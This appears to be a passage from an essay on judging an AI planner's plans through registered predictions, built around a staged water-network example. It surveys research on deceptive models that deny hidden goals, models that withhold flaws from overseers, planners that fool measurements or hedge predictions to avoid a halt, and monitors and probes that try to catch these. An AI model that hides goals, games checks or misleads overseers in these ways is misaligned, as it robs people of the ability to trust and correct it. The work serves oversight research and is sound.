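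The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the dispute over how much a correct prediction shows to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes suggested that prediction seems to matter because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other ground for it. On his account, that ground strengthens the hypothesis, and a mere guess gains no support from being made in advance.

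Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* retells a thought experiment that the philosopher Maher uses to defend prediction. Peter predicts 99 flips of a coin without seeing any and gets them all right. Adel watches the same flips and writes them down. Both then say that the hundredth will be heads. Most people would trust Peter and give Adel a 50% chance of being right, because Peter's record suggests that he has a reliable method, while Adel's list is no evidence that he has one. In a version by another philosopher, Marc Lange, the 99 flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. Adel's forecast for the hundredth then seems about as good as Peter's, since anyone can see the pattern. Predicting in advance matters less when others can inspect the basis for the forecast.

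Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, reach a similar conclusion from statistics. Measurements contain noise, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can match both the pattern and the noise. For example, a formula with seven adjustable numbers can reproduce seven nights of flow readings exactly, including the night when a meter stuck, and then predict the following week's readings badly. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against this overfitting.

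"Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting" compares Penny, who builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, with Annie, who builds hers on all of it. A standard score for such theories rises with fit to the data and falls with each adjustable parameter. If we know both theories and can compute their scores, who predicted what makes no further difference. If we do not know the theories, or how Penny and Annie arrived at them, Penny's successful prediction is evidence that her theory is not overfitted.

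An overseer who cannot follow the planner's reasoning is in the second situation, so Keynes's objection is weaker here than among scientists who can read each other's arguments. The planner may have excellent grounds for its forecast, but the overseer cannot assess them, and successful predictions are some of the best evidence that they exist. The philosopher Eric Barnes likewise argues that when an expert's prediction succeeds, it confirms the background beliefs that led the expert to make it.

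Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, identifies the problem with a planner that can explain any result. Whenever a result conflicts with its hypothesis, such a planner can find an extra assumption that removes the conflict and report the hypothesis and assumption together. It can attribute a flow of 68 to a jammed valve, 30 to a main closed by mistake, and 75 to new leaks that opened as the old ones shrank. Each explanation might be true, but a planner that always does this will never conclude that the hypothesis is false, so none of these results has tested it. Mayo still accepts some claims built from the data, as the example of the DNA match showed.

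In a middle case, a planner uses a result to fill in a missing number. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall denies that the time order of theory and evidence matters in itself. He gives an example from optics, in which physicists who use the bright and dark bands from a sodium lamp to calculate the light's wavelength cannot also count those bands as evidence that light is a wave. Similarly, a planner may use the reading of 52 to work out how strongly leaks in this district respond to pressure. That reading then cannot support the assumption that pressure drives the leakage, but the next stage's reading can.

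Registration fits awkwardly with likelihood ratios, as Mayo argues in *Severe Testing*. The ratio depends only on how probable each hypothesis made the result, not on when anyone thought of the hypothesis. She quotes the statistician George Barnard's observation that there is always a rival hypothesis on which "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". That rival gives the result a probability of 1, so it does better than any honest forecast. Bayesians can answer that a hypothesis tailored to the result deserves low prior odds, but an overseer who does not understand the subject has no good way to set them. The overseer also cannot tell afterward what probability the planner's account gave to a flow between 40 and 60 unless the planner registered it. The record shows that it was 90%, which is useful even to someone who reasons only with likelihood ratios.

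Dellsén, in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives a reason to prefer accommodation, which means fitting a theory to data already collected. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to make the data fit it, whereas one who will fit the theory to the data later does not. Self-deception alone can distort the data. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and more than 40 French scientists reported reproducing his observations, although N-rays do not exist. Dellsén accepts that prediction can have advantages, but argues that in some cases the greater trustworthiness of accommodated data may outweigh them.

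His method also shows how far doubt about a reading weakens the support it gives a plan. If the overseer starts at even odds and is certain that the night flow was in range, confidence in the plan rises from 50% to 64%. If the overseer is certain that the flow was out of range, confidence falls to 17%. An overseer who is 80% sure that the flow was in range takes the weighted average of these two figures, which is 55%, so a modest doubt about the meter removes most of the gain.

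Choi argues that preregistration answers Dellsén's concern. Preregistration alone would not be enough for a planner that can alter the meter's output, because the planner knows exactly which range to hit. Dellsén's concern is therefore a strong reason for the overseer's staff to run the instruments. This removes the planner's easiest way to make a false account look right, though the planner can still influence the real flow. Popper's lecture opens with a similar case from the novelist Anthony Trollope, whose Mr Turnbull had predicted evil consequences and was doing his best to bring them about.

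### Which claim the success supports

A likelihood ratio compares two accounts, so a high ratio may provide little evidence about a third. In an example Mayo discusses, someone sees a white swan. The sighting refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the ratio in favour of "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis is infinite. But one sighting is hardly a test of whether the figure is 90% rather than 30%. Einstein's success in 1919 was limited in a similar way. Mayo (2021) accepts that the eclipse tested his law of gravity, but not his whole theory against others that contain the same law.

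An overseer could take the reading of 52 as support for at least four claims about the water plan. Each claim has its own rival, and so its own ratio. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Claim | Rival | Chance of a night flow of 40 to 60: claim, rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's world model is accurate for this district | Leaks here respond to pressure differently | 90%, 50% | 1.8 |
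| The planner is competent | It applied a rule of thumb | 90%, 80% | 1.1 |
| The plan is as described | The crew's instructions also open a boundary valve that the description leaves out | 90%, 90% | 1 |
| The plan is safe | Stage 9 will leave a hospital short of water | 90%, 90% | 1 |

The reading most directly tests the world model, which is the planner's description of how the pipes behave. It supports that model only for this district and for pressures close to those in the test.

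Evidence of a planner's competence has to come from a longer record of predictions. Choi notes that Maher defines a method's reliability as the share of true theories among all those it produces, so a sample that leaves out the failures can mislead badly. The overseer therefore needs every prediction the planner has registered, including those from abandoned plans. The most useful predictions are those where a rule of thumb would have given a different answer. Even a competent planner can have a bad plan, for instance because the city gave it an outdated map.

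To check whether the plan is as described, the overseer needs observations that would come out differently if it were not. If the rival explanation is that a boundary valve is open, the useful observation is the neighbouring district's night flow. If the chance of a steady reading there is 98% with the valve shut and 10% with it open, a steady reading multiplies the odds that the valve is shut by 9.8. The overseer has to think of the rival explanation before choosing what to measure, and some rivals would produce the same readings as the described plan everywhere.

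An accurate prediction does not show that a plan is safe. If the planner predicted that pressure at the highest customer would fall to 10 metres, and it did, the result would support the world model but also show that the plan was harming people. Success in an early stage is also almost no evidence about a harm that only a later stage can cause. If stage 9 demolishes a reservoir, a correct prediction of night flow in stage 4 barely changes the odds that the demolition will cause harm. Before the demolition, the overseer could require a stage in which the crew shuts the reservoir's valves for a week of high demand, with a registered prediction for pressure at the hospital. The crew could reopen the valves if that prediction failed.

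## What correct predictions cannot rule out

Some alternatives to the planner's account predict the same readings. If a harmful plan would bring the night flow to between 40 and 60 litres per second as often as a sound plan would, the likelihood ratio between the two is 1, and a reading in that range does not change the overseer's odds that the plan is sound rather than harmful. More such readings do not change the odds either, because each one multiplies them by 1.

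### A harmful plan that passes every stage

Suppose the overseer of the ten-stage water plan starts with three possibilities: the plan is sound (90%), mistaken (9%), or harmful but as likely as a sound plan to match each registered prediction (1%). As before, each predicted event is 90% likely under a sound plan and 50% under a mistaken one. To update after ten successes, the overseer multiplies each starting belief by the chance of ten successes under that possibility, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

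| Plan | Belief at the start | Chance of ten successes | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 35% | 98.9% |
| Mistaken | 9% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Harmful but matching | 1% | 35% | 1.1% |

The harmful plan has become slightly more likely. Ten successes almost eliminate the mistaken plan, and its 9 percentage points are divided between the other two in their existing ratio of 90 to 1. The harmful plan's probability can therefore never exceed 1 in 91, or 1.099%. It is almost that high after ten stages, so a hundred more successes would barely change it.

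The overseer still has good reason to be more confident, since the chance that something is wrong with the plan has fallen from 10% to about 1.1%. But the harmful plan now accounts for more than 97% of the remaining risk, up from a tenth of the risk at the start. A rule that halts the plan after a failed prediction mainly protects against the mistaken plan, which the overseer has now nearly ruled out.

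A harmful plan can even produce more accurate predictions than a sound one. The sound plan misses one prediction in ten because pipes are hard to predict. If whatever makes the other plan harmful also keeps the readings steady, its predictions might come true 99% of the time. Ten correct predictions would then raise the probability that the plan is the harmful one from 1% to 2.6%.

"Harmful" here describes the plan and implies nothing about the planner's motives. The planner may sincerely believe that the plan is sound.

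### Harm outside the readings

The record for stage 4 covers flow, complaints, pressure at one address and flow in the neighbouring district, but not water quality. All four predictions could come true even if dirty water entered through holes in a leaky pipe, which can happen when the pressure inside briefly drops below that of the water in the surrounding soil. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a variable latent for anyone who cannot observe it directly. Collecting more data does not always make such a variable observable. In one of their examples, a drone streams its laser-scanner data to a person, who sees every point but cannot identify the objects that the drone can infer from them.

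Other harm, like the demolition of the reservoir in stage 9, happens only after all the stages that could have given a warning. Until then, a harmful plan can match a sound one exactly. Similarly, Friedl and colleagues prove that if two goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation, a training method that accepts any capable system may produce one that later pursues the wrong goal.

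A planner may switch to a harmful method partway through a plan even if it was not waiting for a chance to do so. For example, a harmless method might be the best way to cut leakage by 10%, while only a harmful one can cut it by 40%. A planner that always picks the most effective method would then switch to the harmful one after a run of honest successes.

Harm can also occur between measurements. The night-flow reading covers two hours a night, or 14 of the 168 hours in a week, so it would miss a burst at noon that a crew repaired by evening. Averaging can hide harm too. Six nights at 45 litres per second and one at 94 average 52, which is near the middle of the predicted range. Adding a limit for any single night would catch the high reading, but not the noon burst.

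### The diamond and the camera

A measurement can also stop reflecting what it is meant to measure. The standard example comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). A diamond sits in a vault, a camera watches it, and an AI system predicts what the camera will show. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains that the system predicts a picture of a diamond if the diamond will stay where it is, but may predict the same picture if a thief will take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera. The prediction comes true in both cases. People can ask such a system what the camera will show, but they can't directly ask it whether the diamond is there.

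A stage prediction has the same limit, because the planner predicts what a meter will read. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the problem becomes serious when people choose actions by their predicted readings. If they always pick the action that should put the most happy people on camera, they may end up with people who only look happy. A planner that searches thousands of plans for the lowest predicted night flow may find one that lowers the reading without reducing leakage, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The overseer should start with a higher probability that a plan merely produces good readings when the planner has searched more plans.

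Secure instruments do not solve this problem. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper about automatic control of mobile phone networks, points out that a device can accurately report a condition it created itself. The report passes every cryptographic check but still misleads anyone who relies on it. An accurate inlet meter misleads in the same way when a boundary valve is open.

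### Asking the planner what it knows

A system that predicts camera images may have information that no image shows, such as that someone has covered the lens. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a system to report such information. If this problem were solved, an overseer could ask the planner why it predicts that the night flow will fall, and trust the answer.

A system rewarded for answers that people judge correct might learn to give its own best guess, or it might learn to give whatever answer its judges would believe. Both earn the same reward as long as the judges are right. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the judges would go wrong in some situation outside training, feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee the first kind of system, even if every judgement during training was correct. They also prove that if the judges make mistakes during training that the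 system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will give the answers they would believe. The first result does not show how often training would fail, and neither result covers methods that look inside the system.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes one such method. In its example, the picture of a diamond normally stays steady because light keeps reflecting off an object that has not moved. If a robber swaps in a perfect copy "between two frames of video", the picture stays steady because the robber matched the diamond's appearance. A detector that could identify the explanation behind the system's prediction could raise an alarm even though the picture was the same. ARC acknowledges that it does not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". There would also be few normal cases to compare with a new kind of plan.

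Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried simpler versions. They trained language models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in a question and to use a faulty rule of thumb when other names did. They trained the detectors on easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether they could flag use of the faulty rule on hard questions. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random faulty case above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors generally did better on arithmetic than on other subjects, where the average scores for one of the two models were all below 0.8 and many were close to 0.5. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

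Other researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect statements the model believes are false. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to keep a secret and deny it. One of them assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Their two probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to keep secrets. At 0.50, a detector flags lies no more often than honest answers, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly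 because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the secret.

Results improved within months. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled them by whether they contained a known falsehood, and trained larger probes on them. They then compared identical denials of a hidden goal from models with and without that goal. Across eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, one type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 for the June detectors. The new scores still ranged from 0.63 to 0.997.

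The best result came from a model that steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of its lies and wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials. If a probe worked that well on the water planner, and the planner denied that its plan was harmful, a flag would raise the probability that the plan was harmful from 1.1% to about 34%, and no flag would lower it to about 0.07%. But when the instructions described the user as a free-tier customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the same model's denials of that goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in that case. They note that a probe can only be as accurate as the model's own belief, so it would also clear a planner that mistakenly believed its plan was harmless.

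A probe with a high overall score can also miss many deceptive runs. When false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns in *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent falsified something. At a 1% limit, it caught 18.9%. Results also depend on what a probe is trained on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which reward training cut probes' average score on unfamiliar material to 0.376, which is worse than guessing. In the paper's own tests, probes trained only on honest contexts scored near zero, while probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts separated true from false perfectly.

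The secrets of test models may be too easy to extract. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a few rounds of prompting can extract a model's secret, success on that model is little evidence about more capable ones. Finke and colleagues trained a model to report the kinds of software flaw that a weaker overseer would find anyway and to withhold the kinds the overseer would miss. The overseer could not distinguish this model from an honest one by checking its answers. Based on tests of unreleased models, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

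### Predictions as statements of intention

Unlike a weather forecaster, a planner can affect what it predicts, because it predicts the results of its own plan. Its prediction is therefore partly a statement of intention, and a correct one can show that the planner is able to do what it intended without showing that its assumptions were right. Similarly, if a builder promises to finish a house by June and does so, the client learns that the builder can meet a deadline, but not whether the builder was right about the soil under the house.

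A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps a room at 20 whether the window is open or shut. The thermometer shows that the heating works but not whether the window is open, although the fuel bill would show that. Likewise, if the planner may adjust the valves every night until the meter reads about 50, its prediction of 40 to 60 will come true under almost any theory of how the pipes leak. Suppose a mistaken planner with that freedom succeeds 88% of the time instead of 50%. Ten successes then multiply the odds that the plan is sound by 1.25 instead of 357.

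Hubinger and colleagues assume that their predictive models make each prediction as accurate as possible and never act to make later predictions easier. An overseer cannot assume this of a planner, whose job is to change the world, and rewarding accurate forecasts could further encourage the planner to make outcomes easier to predict.

Registering the action in advance limits the planner's ability to make a prediction come true by adjusting as it goes. In stage 4, a crew changes the valve settings once and leaves them alone while the flow is measured. The flow then depends on the pipes, so it tests the planner's account of them. When a stage needs continual adjustment, the planner can also register how much it expects to make. If it predicts two small changes and needs fifteen large ones, its account was wrong even though the flow stayed on target. Forecasts for a district where no work is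 under way are an even cleaner test, provided the planner cannot affect that district.

### Choosing what to measure

The overseer can help by choosing which quantities the planner must predict, because a planner that chose them itself could leave out any that would look bad. As with invariants, the overseer can list what it wants to protect without understanding the plan, but it will miss any harms it doesn't think of.

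The most useful quantities are those that distinguish the sound plan from the harmful one. For the boundary valve, the neighbouring district's night flow does this with a ratio of 9.8. If all of the remaining 1.1% were plans that open that valve, one steady reading there would cut it to about 0.11%, which no number of correct predictions about the district's own night flow could do. If only half were such plans, the total would fall to about 0.6%, because the reading would not count against the other harmful plans. When two plans do not differ until a late stage, the overseer has to create a difference earlier, as with the trial week in which the crew shuts the reservoir's valves.

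Independent sensors help if one instrument fails or someone tampers with it, but sensors can agree and still be wrong. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reports that detectors which look only for statistical irregularities do much worse when the false readings agree with one another. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which used data from a real industrial plant, one detector did no better than chance when the false readings stayed physically consistent. A different kind of measurement, such as a crew listening for leaks along the street, is safer than a second meter on the same pipe because it does not depend on the inlet meter or the boundary valves.

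The overseer can also keep some of the quantities it checks secret, so that the planner cannot tailor its plan to them. But then the planner cannot register predictions for those quantities, and the overseer would need expected values from another source, such as an independent world model.

Alternatively, the planner could register predictions for 200 quantities, and the overseer could pick 20 of them at random to measure. If a harmful plan would make five of the 200 predictions wrong, the overseer has a 41% chance of measuring at least one of the five. Over four such stages, with a new random draw at each, the chance rises to 88%. A long list also makes it harder for the planner to leave out the harm, because if it forecasts the abnormal values correctly, the overseer can see them before approving the stage.

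### Detect Goodhart and shut down

The forum post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* suggests describing a goal in many overlapping ways, giving the planner only some of the descriptions, and using the rest to check the plan. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The post compares a plan that exploits a badly specified goal to an overfitted statistical model, which researchers can detect with data they kept out of its training.

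In its simplest example, the planner's goal is hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes. The conditions withheld from the planner include no loud noises, the usual number of people in the house, normal use of water and energy, and coffee made with the kettle in the kitchen. If a plan that aims only at the coffee also meets the other conditions, that is a good sign. If it does not, the goal is unsafe and people need to rework it.

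The check uses a world model's predictions of a plan's consequences, so it can reject a strange plan before anything happens, but any errors in the model can make the check wrong too. The post's author hopes to extend it to failures that become visible only halfway through a plan. In a staged plan, the overseer could measure some of the held-back conditions after each stage.

The proposal assumes that people won't keep reworking the goal until some plan passes. If a bad plan has a 20% chance of passing, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance that at least one will pass. More importantly, the proposal assumes that the planner does not know about the check. Otherwise, according to the post, "a clever planner will treat the validation step as an obstacle".

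For planners that might know their plans will be checked, the post suggests a conditional goal: get the coffee if people have specified that goal correctly, and otherwise shut down. The system would treat "correctly specified" as a fact to discover, like a fact about the past, so it would have no reason to rig the test. To run the test, it would call a planning process that aims only to get the coffee and believes its plan will go ahead unchecked. The post calls keeping the check secret from this process a "load bearing assumption". As a backstop, the system would value shutting down more than continuing, so if it did rig the test, it would do so in favor of shutting down.

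One commenter objected that the held-back conditions could block ingenious solutions that people would have welcomed. The author replied that this is not a problem if the conditions contain only things people actually want. Another commenter doubted that the system would refrain from tampering with the test. The author compared the system to a patient, who leaves a medical test alone because the result determines what to do next. The second commenter answered that a patient already wants to be healthy, whereas a system would value the truth about its plan only if it already wanted what people want. The author replied that the conditional goal is built to make that truth useful to the system. This reply depends on the goal having been put into the system correctly.

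Keeping the check secret may also be difficult. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which the AI company Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may also better understand how people monitor them. A random draw from 200 registered predictions depends less on secrecy, because the planner can know about the draw without knowing which 20 quantities the overseer will measure.

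## How vague and hedged predictions can be refused

If a missed prediction halts the plan, the planner does best by predicting as little as possible. Suppose it honestly gives a 90% range for each of the ten stages of the water plan. Even if the plan is sound, there is a 65% chance that at least one reading will fall outside its range and trigger the halt rule. If the planner widens every range until it is 99.9% sure, that chance drops to 1%. The overseer then learns almost nothing, and the planner faces no penalty for the wider ranges. Even a planner that sincerely believes in its plan has this incentive, because it has just as much to gain from keeping the plan running.

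There are five common ways to predict too little, each illustrated here with a forecast for stage 4.

| Form | Example | How it avoids a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined words | "Leakage will fall substantially and complaints will stay normal." | The planner can decide afterwards what counts as substantial or normal. |
| Wide range | "Night flow will be between 10 and 74, with 99% probability." | Almost any fall from 75 fits. |
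| Middling probability | "There is a 60% chance of a night flow between 40 and 60." | After a reading of 68, the planner can point out that it gave such results 40%. |
| Escape clause | "Night flow will be between 40 and 60 unless demand is unusual." | After a reading of 68, the planner can call the demand unusual. |
| True without the plan | "Night flow will stay below 85." | The flow was below 85 before anyone touched a valve. |

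Some loose wording is accidental. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry and then try to settle them. They had to throw out five of the 92 that were still open, even though mathematical language is unusually precise. Three were not clear true-or-false questions. The model "solved" the other two by using gaps in the wording. One question let a certain quantity equal zero, in which case its equation imposed no real condition.

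### Checks before the stage runs

To catch undefined words and escape clauses, the overseer can show the prediction to two people who have not spoken to the planner or to each other. Both get the same list of invented results, such as a flow of exactly 60, a week in which the meter failed on three nights, or 41 complaints from one angry customer. They mark each result as a hit, a miss or untested. If their answers differ, the planner has to rewrite the prediction. People exploit loose wording when money is at stake. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets constantly trick users by gaming the criteria for settling a question.

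Khaitan and colleagues used a related check on the computer-readable versions of their conjectures. One model translated each version back into English, with instructions to keep any errors, and a second model compared the translation with the original. The check exposed a missing change of scale in one early draft that would have made a condition empty. An overseer could likewise have one model turn a stage prediction into a program that reads the meter log, and have another describe in English what the program counts as a miss.

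A prediction can keep an exception if an instrument can show whether it applies, such as "unless the hydrants draw more than 3 litres per second". The planner should also state how likely the exception is. If it gives 40%, the overseer knows that the stage may well go untested.

Two strangers would agree on whether "Night flow will stay below 85" came true, but the prediction may still be too safe to be useful. To detect this, the overseer needs a baseline forecast made without the planner's help. Meteorologists use such baselines. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), by the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery, gives the example of forecasting the high temperature in Seattle on July 4, where the baseline might be the record of past July 4 highs.

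Two baselines are useful for stage 4. The first is that nothing changes and the night flow should stay between 72 and 78, so a prediction that fits this range cannot show that the new valve settings did anything. The second is the rule of thumb for pressure and leakage, which gives roughly 44 to 63. If a prediction of 40 to 60 comes true, it is good evidence against the first baseline but hardly any against the second. If weather or a holiday might change the flow across the city, a similar district with untouched valves is a better baseline than last week's readings.

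The overseer can then set a minimum information content, using the expected weight of evidence in bits. If the planner gives an outcome probability p and the rival hypothesis gives it probability r, a planner whose probability is right can expect the prediction to yield:

p × log₂(p ÷ r) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) ÷ (1 − r))

| Prediction for stage 4 | Planner | Rival | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|
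| Between 40 and 60 | 90% | 50% | 0.53 |
| Between 40 and 60, hedged | 60% | 50% | 0.03 |
| Between 10 and 74 | 99% | 95% | 0.04 |
| Below 85 | 99% | 99% | 0 |

The hedged prediction carries about one-eighteenth as much information as the first. Going from even odds to 1,000 to 1 would take an average of about 343 stages with predictions like the hedged one, instead of 19 with predictions like the first. Requiring each prediction to carry at least 0.25 bits of information would exclude the last three in the table. If the rival assigns a probability of 50%, the planner would have to assign about 79% or more to meet that minimum.

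Sometimes the planner has no basis for a precise prediction. A wide range can also reflect sensible caution, as in the deliberately broad world models of some guaranteed-safe designs. The overseer should not push such a planner to claim 90% confidence. It can ask for a different measurement or a smaller first step, such as changing one valve and monitoring one street. If the stage is inexpensive and easy to reverse, the overseer might let it run anyway and record it as untested.

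A planner can meet the minimum probability by overstating its confidence. For example, a planner that believes a prediction is 60% likely can write 90%. The exaggeration can't be detected until results come in, so the overseer also has to score the predictions afterwards.

### Scoring the results

A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a number. It is proper if reporting its real belief gives a forecaster the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea to I. J. Good in 1952.

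Many rules that look reasonable fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A planner that believes 90% expects a penalty of 0.18 if it says 90% but only 0.10 if it says 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Squaring the gap, which gives the Brier score, fixes this. The same planner then expects a penalty of 0.09 if it says 90%, 0.10 if it says 100% and 0.18 if it says 60%, so exaggerating and hedging both increase its expected penalty.

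For ranges, Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score. Written as a penalty for a 90% range, it is:

penalty = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the result misses it

The penalty for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. The multiplier is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss, so a 99% range would have a multiplier of 200. If the planner predicts a night flow of 40 to 60 and the flow is 52, the penalty is 20. If the flow is 62, the penalty is 20 + 20 × 2 = 60. For that reading, a prediction of 20 to 80 would also have a penalty of 60, even though its range contained the result. A prediction of 50 to 54 would have a penalty of 4 + 20 × 8 = 164.

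A planner minimises its expected penalty by stating an honest range. Suppose its beliefs about a flow follow a bell curve around 50, with a 90% chance that the flow is between 40 and 60. Its expected penalty is about 25 if it states that range, about 38 if it states 45 to 55, and about 60 if it states 20 to 80.

The interval score also detects faults that a simple count of hits misses. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts by each of three methods, all of which produced ranges that contained the result about 95% of the time, as intended. One method gave the same range regardless of current conditions, and its average penalty was 16.09. Another gave the narrowest ranges on average but made them too narrow when the outcome was most uncertain. Its average penalty was 10.64, compared with 9.55 for the third method, which gave the correct ranges. A planner that gives every stage the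 same comfortable margin has the same fault as the first method.

The overseer can use a skill score to measure how much better the planner did than the baseline. The score divides the planner's improvement by the largest improvement possible, so 0 means no better and 1 means perfect. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier score, the advantage from hedging fades as independent forecasts accumulate, but a ten-stage plan has few of them. Subtracting the baseline's penalty from the planner's, without dividing, avoids the problem because the planner's report can't change the baseline's penalty.

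None of this has any effect unless something depends on the score, such as the planner's reward in training or the approval of its later plans. The halt rule also gives the planner a reason to widen its ranges. In the bell-curve example, if a halt is as bad for the planner as 100 penalty points, its best range becomes about 37 to 63 instead of 40 to 60, and it expects to miss the wider range only 3% of the time. Over many stages, the overseer could notice that 97% of results fell within ranges labelled 90%.

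### How accurate language models' probabilities are

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply, so that those it calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time. On hard tasks, language models are usually overconfident. Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that passed their checks, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. The estimates were still useful for ranking, since the model settled 24% of the problems to which it gave 75% or more and 7% of the rest. Letting the model choose the problems probably made the overconfidence worse, because the problems it rated highly included those it had overrated. The same bias arises when a planner picks the most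 promising of many plans.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found large gaps between confidence and accuracy in programming too. They showed models a finished attempt at each of 100 difficult tasks and asked how likely it was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but 35% of the attempts were correct. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%. Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, though the difference could be due to chance. When told to look for bugs first, the models rated 45% of failed attempts at least 70% likely to succeed, down from 72%. An overseer could similarly make a planner list the ways a stage might fail before it gives a probability.

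Models' ranges for uncertain quantities tend to be too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested 90% ranges from 11 models, and those from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the true value 79.1% of the time. At that rate, a sound ten-stage plan would finish without a missed prediction about 10% of the time, instead of the 35% expected if the ranges were accurate, so overconfidence would stop many good plans.

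Asking a model for more confidence may not make its ranges more reliable. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on rough numerical estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time, and this rate hardly changed as the requested confidence rose from 90% to 99.8%.

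Models are overconfident only on some questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on easy ones. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in models' probabilities for football results. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Stage predictions are different because they are conditional on somebody taking a particular action. Alexander puts such conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

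An overseer can correct a planner whose errors are steady. Epstein and colleagues use a method called conformal prediction. Applied to the water planner's 90% ranges, it would work like this:

1. For each past range, record how far outside it the result fell, using a negative number for results inside.
2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest. With 19 past results, take the 18th.
3. Move both ends of the next range outwards by that amount. If the 18th distance is 4 litres per second, 40 to 60 becomes 36 to 64.

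The new range will contain the result at least 90% of the time if the new stage resembles the old ones. This guarantee fails if, for example, stage 9 is a demolition and all the earlier results came from valve changes. In Epstein and colleagues' tests, the method raised the coverage of 99% ranges to 99%. A 90% range needs at least nine past results, so a ten-stage plan has to take them from earlier plans.

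Developers can also improve the planner's own confidence estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent's confidence at each step on whether the whole task eventually succeeded. After this training, a weak agent's confidence reliably predicted the outcome early in the task. Most winners of the forecasting contests in Metaculus' *FutureEval* adjust their probabilities after producing them and cap extreme ones.

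### Why a calibrated record is not enough

A perfectly calibrated forecaster may know very little. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on half of the days when the second forecaster says 50%. The Brier score gives the first an average penalty of 0 and the second 0.25.

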